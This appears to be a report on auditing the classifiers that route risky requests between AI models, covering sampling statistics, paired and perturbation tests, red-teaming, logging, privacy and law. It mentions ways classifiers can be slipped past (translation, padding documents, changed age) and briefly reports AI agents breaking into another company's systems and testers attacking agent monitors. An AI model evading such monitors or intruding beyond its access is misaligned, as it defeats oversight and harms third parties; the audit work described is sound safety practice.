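In the million-request example, about one unflagged request in 19,800 is a miss, so a random sample of 3,000 unflagged requests has an 86% chance of containing no misses. When a sample of n contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, that is 1 in 1,000, or roughly 989 misses across all unflagged requests. The classifier caught 950 risky requests, so its sensitivity could be as low as 49%.

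| Unflagged requests checked | Misses found | Estimated sensitivity | Lowest plausible sensitivity (95% confidence) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 | 0 | 100% | 49% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 74% | 38% |
| 30,000 | 1 | 97% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 95% | 90% |

Checking 100,000 requests at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. An auditor can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, usually just below the classifier's threshold, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

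Suppose 45 of the 50 misses are among the 19,060 unflagged requests with the highest scores, and 5 are among the other 970,000. The auditor checks half of the first group and 1% of the second, a total of 19,230 requests. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditor counts each miss found in the first group as 2 and each miss found in the second as 100. A simple random sample would need about 84,000 requests to produce estimates with the same spread around the true figure.

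The drawback is that the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding none of the five misses with low scores. The estimate would then be about 45 misses, which is close to the truth, but the data would also be compatible with about 300 more. If the classifier had given low scores to 100 dangerous requests in an unfamiliar language, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing none of them.

An auditor can use a stronger model to screen all the unflagged requests, then sample heavily from those it rates as risky. This helps only if the stronger model detects what the classifier missed, so the auditor still needs a random sample of the rest.

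Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real misses. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests as risky, a sample of 100,000 will produce about 100 false misses alongside the five real ones. A second expert should therefore check every apparent miss without seeing the first expert's verdict, and do the same for a random selection of requests labelled ordinary, since reviewers can also overlook risky ones.

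### Sending the same request to both models

To measure how much harm a switch prevents, the auditor sends both models the same request and conversation history several times, because answers vary. Experts then rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For escalation, clinicians can rate how well each answer responds to a person in distress. For fallback, experts should rate how much further each answer would take an attacker than existing tools would.

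Suppose the default model gives the more harmful answer to 70 of 200 risky requests, the receiving model does so for 15, and the other 115 are ties. Routing helps overall, but the auditor should look for a pattern in the 15. They might all come from long conversations in which the receiving model continued the default model's bad advice. Running the same comparison on harmless requests shows how false alarms affect the quality of answers.

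Anthropic made a limited comparison of this kind when it gave weaker models the tasks from Amazon's report. An independent auditor would choose the tasks beforehand and include some that probably only the stronger model could do.

To test the default model on flagged requests, the provider has to let the auditor turn off the router, which would otherwise send those requests to another model. Agents also need to run in an isolated copy of their working environment, because replaying a task could otherwise delete files or send emails again.

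### Changing one detail at a time

Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, in which normal blood results made a suicide-crisis banner disappear, is a good model for the next step. An auditor could similarly translate a risky request, add a long, irrelevant document to it, or change the user's stated age.

Only the pairs that get different decisions count as evidence. Suppose adding a document to 400 risky requests removes the flag from 30 and adds one to 10. If the document had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tests. The auditor should also record the scores. A fall from 30% to 2% doesn't change the decision when the threshold is 1%, but a slightly longer document might push the score below it.

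Comparing languages and user groups requires oversampling the smaller ones. If 2% of traffic is in Polish, a random sample of 100,000 requests will contain about 2,000 Polish ones, probably with no risky requests that the classifier missed. Written test cases are more practical for measuring sensitivity in small groups. If a classifier catches 28 of 30 risky Polish requests, its true sensitivity on requests of that kind could plausibly be from 79% to 98%. If it catches 285 of 300, the range narrows to 92%–97%.

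The labels have to suit each group too. Crosier, Mehmood and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Trauma Undertriage*, note that the usual injury scores are less accurate for children because researchers derived them from adult data. Reviewers who judge Polish messages through an English translation could similarly miss an idiom that a Polish speaker would recognise as a sign of danger.

Auditors should also report how many people in each group they checked. In the Dutch triage study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 4,456 people took part, but the researchers compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126.

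### Whole conversations and determined attackers

Some risks become visible only over many messages, so the sample should include whole conversations. For each risky conversation, the auditor records when the system switched models and what the default model had already output. A classifier that flags every attack at the twentieth message has perfect sensitivity when measured per conversation, but most of the harm may have happened by then.

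The sample should include conversations that end early. Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita (2026), in *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center*, found that 23.4% of the severely injured children who reached intensive care had been under-triaged. They warn that this figure leaves out children who died on the way or were never transferred. An audit that followed only users who kept writing would similarly miss anyone who left after one bad answer.

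An audit also has to test the classifier against people who change their approach when a request fails. Government testers have done this with Anthropic's earlier classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave several versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release.

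An auditor should report how many hours and attempts each successful attack took, what the testers could see, and whether the provider was also banning suspicious accounts. These results should be kept separate from the miss rate, because the number of successful attacks in a contest depends on the testers' skill and does not measure how often the classifier misses risky requests in ordinary traffic. After the provider fixes a flaw, the same testers should try again, because a fix may block only the wording they used the first time. A severity scale like the one Anthropic has drafted can help decide which flaws to fix first.

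### Repeating the audit after a change

A new threshold, a retrained classifier, new instructions or a new version of either model can invalidate earlier audit results. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the model for flagged biology questions, the amount of harm each correct switch prevented could have changed even if the classifier stayed the same.

The full audit needs repeating each time the classifier changes, but comparing the old and new classifiers can give early results. The provider runs both on the same traffic but uses only the old one to route requests, and the auditor checks the requests that the two classify differently.

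In the earlier example based on Anthropic's biology update, the old classifier flagged 10,000 requests and the new one flagged 1,500. If all 1,500 were among the original 10,000, the new classifier would let through 8,500 requests that the old one caught. An auditor who checked a random 3,000 of those and found nothing dangerous could be 95% confident that the update let through no more than six dangerous requests that the old classifier had caught. At two minutes per request, the check would take about 100 hours. Anthropic may have done something similar, but it published only the drop in fallbacks.

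This comparison doesn't detect requests that both classifiers miss, so a provider that relies on it alone could keep missing the same requests after every update.

### What to log and publish

The auditor can reconstruct a routing decision only if the provider recorded it at the time.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Classifier version, score and threshold | Recalculating results at another threshold |
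| Name and version of the model that wrote each reply | Finding requests that went to the wrong model |
| Whether the user saw a notice, reworded the request or switched back | Finding false alarms and attempts to probe the classifier |
| The chance each request had of entering the audit sample | Weighting the results correctly |
| Experts' labels and any later evidence, such as an appeal or a ban | Counting misses and labelling errors |
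| What staff or software did after a flag | Finding flags that changed nothing |

After every retuning, the provider should publish the classifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, with the underlying counts, margins of error, and an explanation of how the auditor looked for misses. It should also publish the share of flags that were correct, the versions tested, and separate results for each subject and language with enough data.

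The main objection to publishing detailed results is that they could help attackers. If a table showed that the classifier misses a third of dangerous requests in one language, attackers would know which language to try. The provider could share that detail with auditors in confidence and publish it after fixing the problem. An overall rate reveals much less, and OpenAI has already published test figures of this kind for GPT-5.3-Codex.

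### Who can carry out the audit

Outsiders who see only a model's outputs can run paired tests, compare results across languages and attack the system, but only if they can tell when it switches models. They can't sample real traffic, so they can't estimate how many risky requests the classifier misses in ordinary use. Researchers who send hundreds of dangerous requests may also look like misusers and lose their accounts.

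Government testers can get further because Anthropic has promised US agencies early access, with company engineers working alongside the testers. But the public may learn little from this testing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are best placed to do the whole audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Testing the finished model from outside doesn't reveal these procedures. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing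 to do this work, but the argument applies well to routing, where flagging a request is useless if nothing is done in response.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, evaluators spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

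Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Companies could remove sensitive information from the reports, but could not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The proposals focus on companies' internal use of AI, so an audit of user-facing routers would need a wider scope.

Arrangements for independent evaluation are still developing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes testing safeguards, which could cover the routing classifiers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially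 on the company they assess, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they leave out the routing of ChatGPT users in distress.

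### Data retention and privacy

An auditor can't look for misses in conversations that the provider has deleted, so Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models matters. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. It changed nothing for consumer plans, which already involved retention.

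By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and they can't alter the log of their access.

These protections can also recreate verification bias. If reviewers usually read a conversation because it was flagged, they will rarely see the risky ones the classifier missed. Deletion has a similar effect, because flagged conversations may be kept after 30 days while nearly all the others are deleted. The auditor therefore needs separate permission to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, and has to draw that sample within the 30 days.

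Many businesses can't let an outside company store their data for even 30 days. Some handle privileged legal documents or health data under rules about who may see them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated monitoring looks for patterns across a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention.

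Anthropic only partly reversed its data retention requirement. Its *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default after the release of Fable 5.2 in November, although CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented the change as a reversal. The classifiers that check requests as they arrive apply to every customer, regardless of retention.

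OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, but OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem, not the conversation. A customer can choose to share more when appealing a decision.

Both systems protect privacy better than central storage, and both can still detect attacks spread over many requests. They are weak for auditing because customers receive the flags, which leaves nobody with a reason to look for misses. A customer's own staff could label a random sample of unflagged requests and send the provider only the totals. For customers without such arrangements, 30 days of storage seems justified if the provider uses it to measure misses as well as to catch misusers. The storage is harder to defend if people read only what the classifier flagged.

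Reading even a random sample of conversations about suicide or mental illness is a serious intrusion. An auditor could remove names, limit the sample to what the calculation needs, and rely more on written test cases. But written cases can't show how often the classifier misses real people in crisis, so it is hard to avoid reading some real conversations.

### Legal duties

The law requires some independent testing of AI models, but the rules are not specific to routing. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They also cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Their summary gives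 no start date for the Illinois audits, so the requirement may not be in force yet.

Neither rule, as described, requires a developer to measure or publish a classifier's miss rate. An Illinois audit might still examine a router if the developer's framework relied on it to prevent catastrophic harm.

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, but for now the provider largely decides what an auditor of its router can see.
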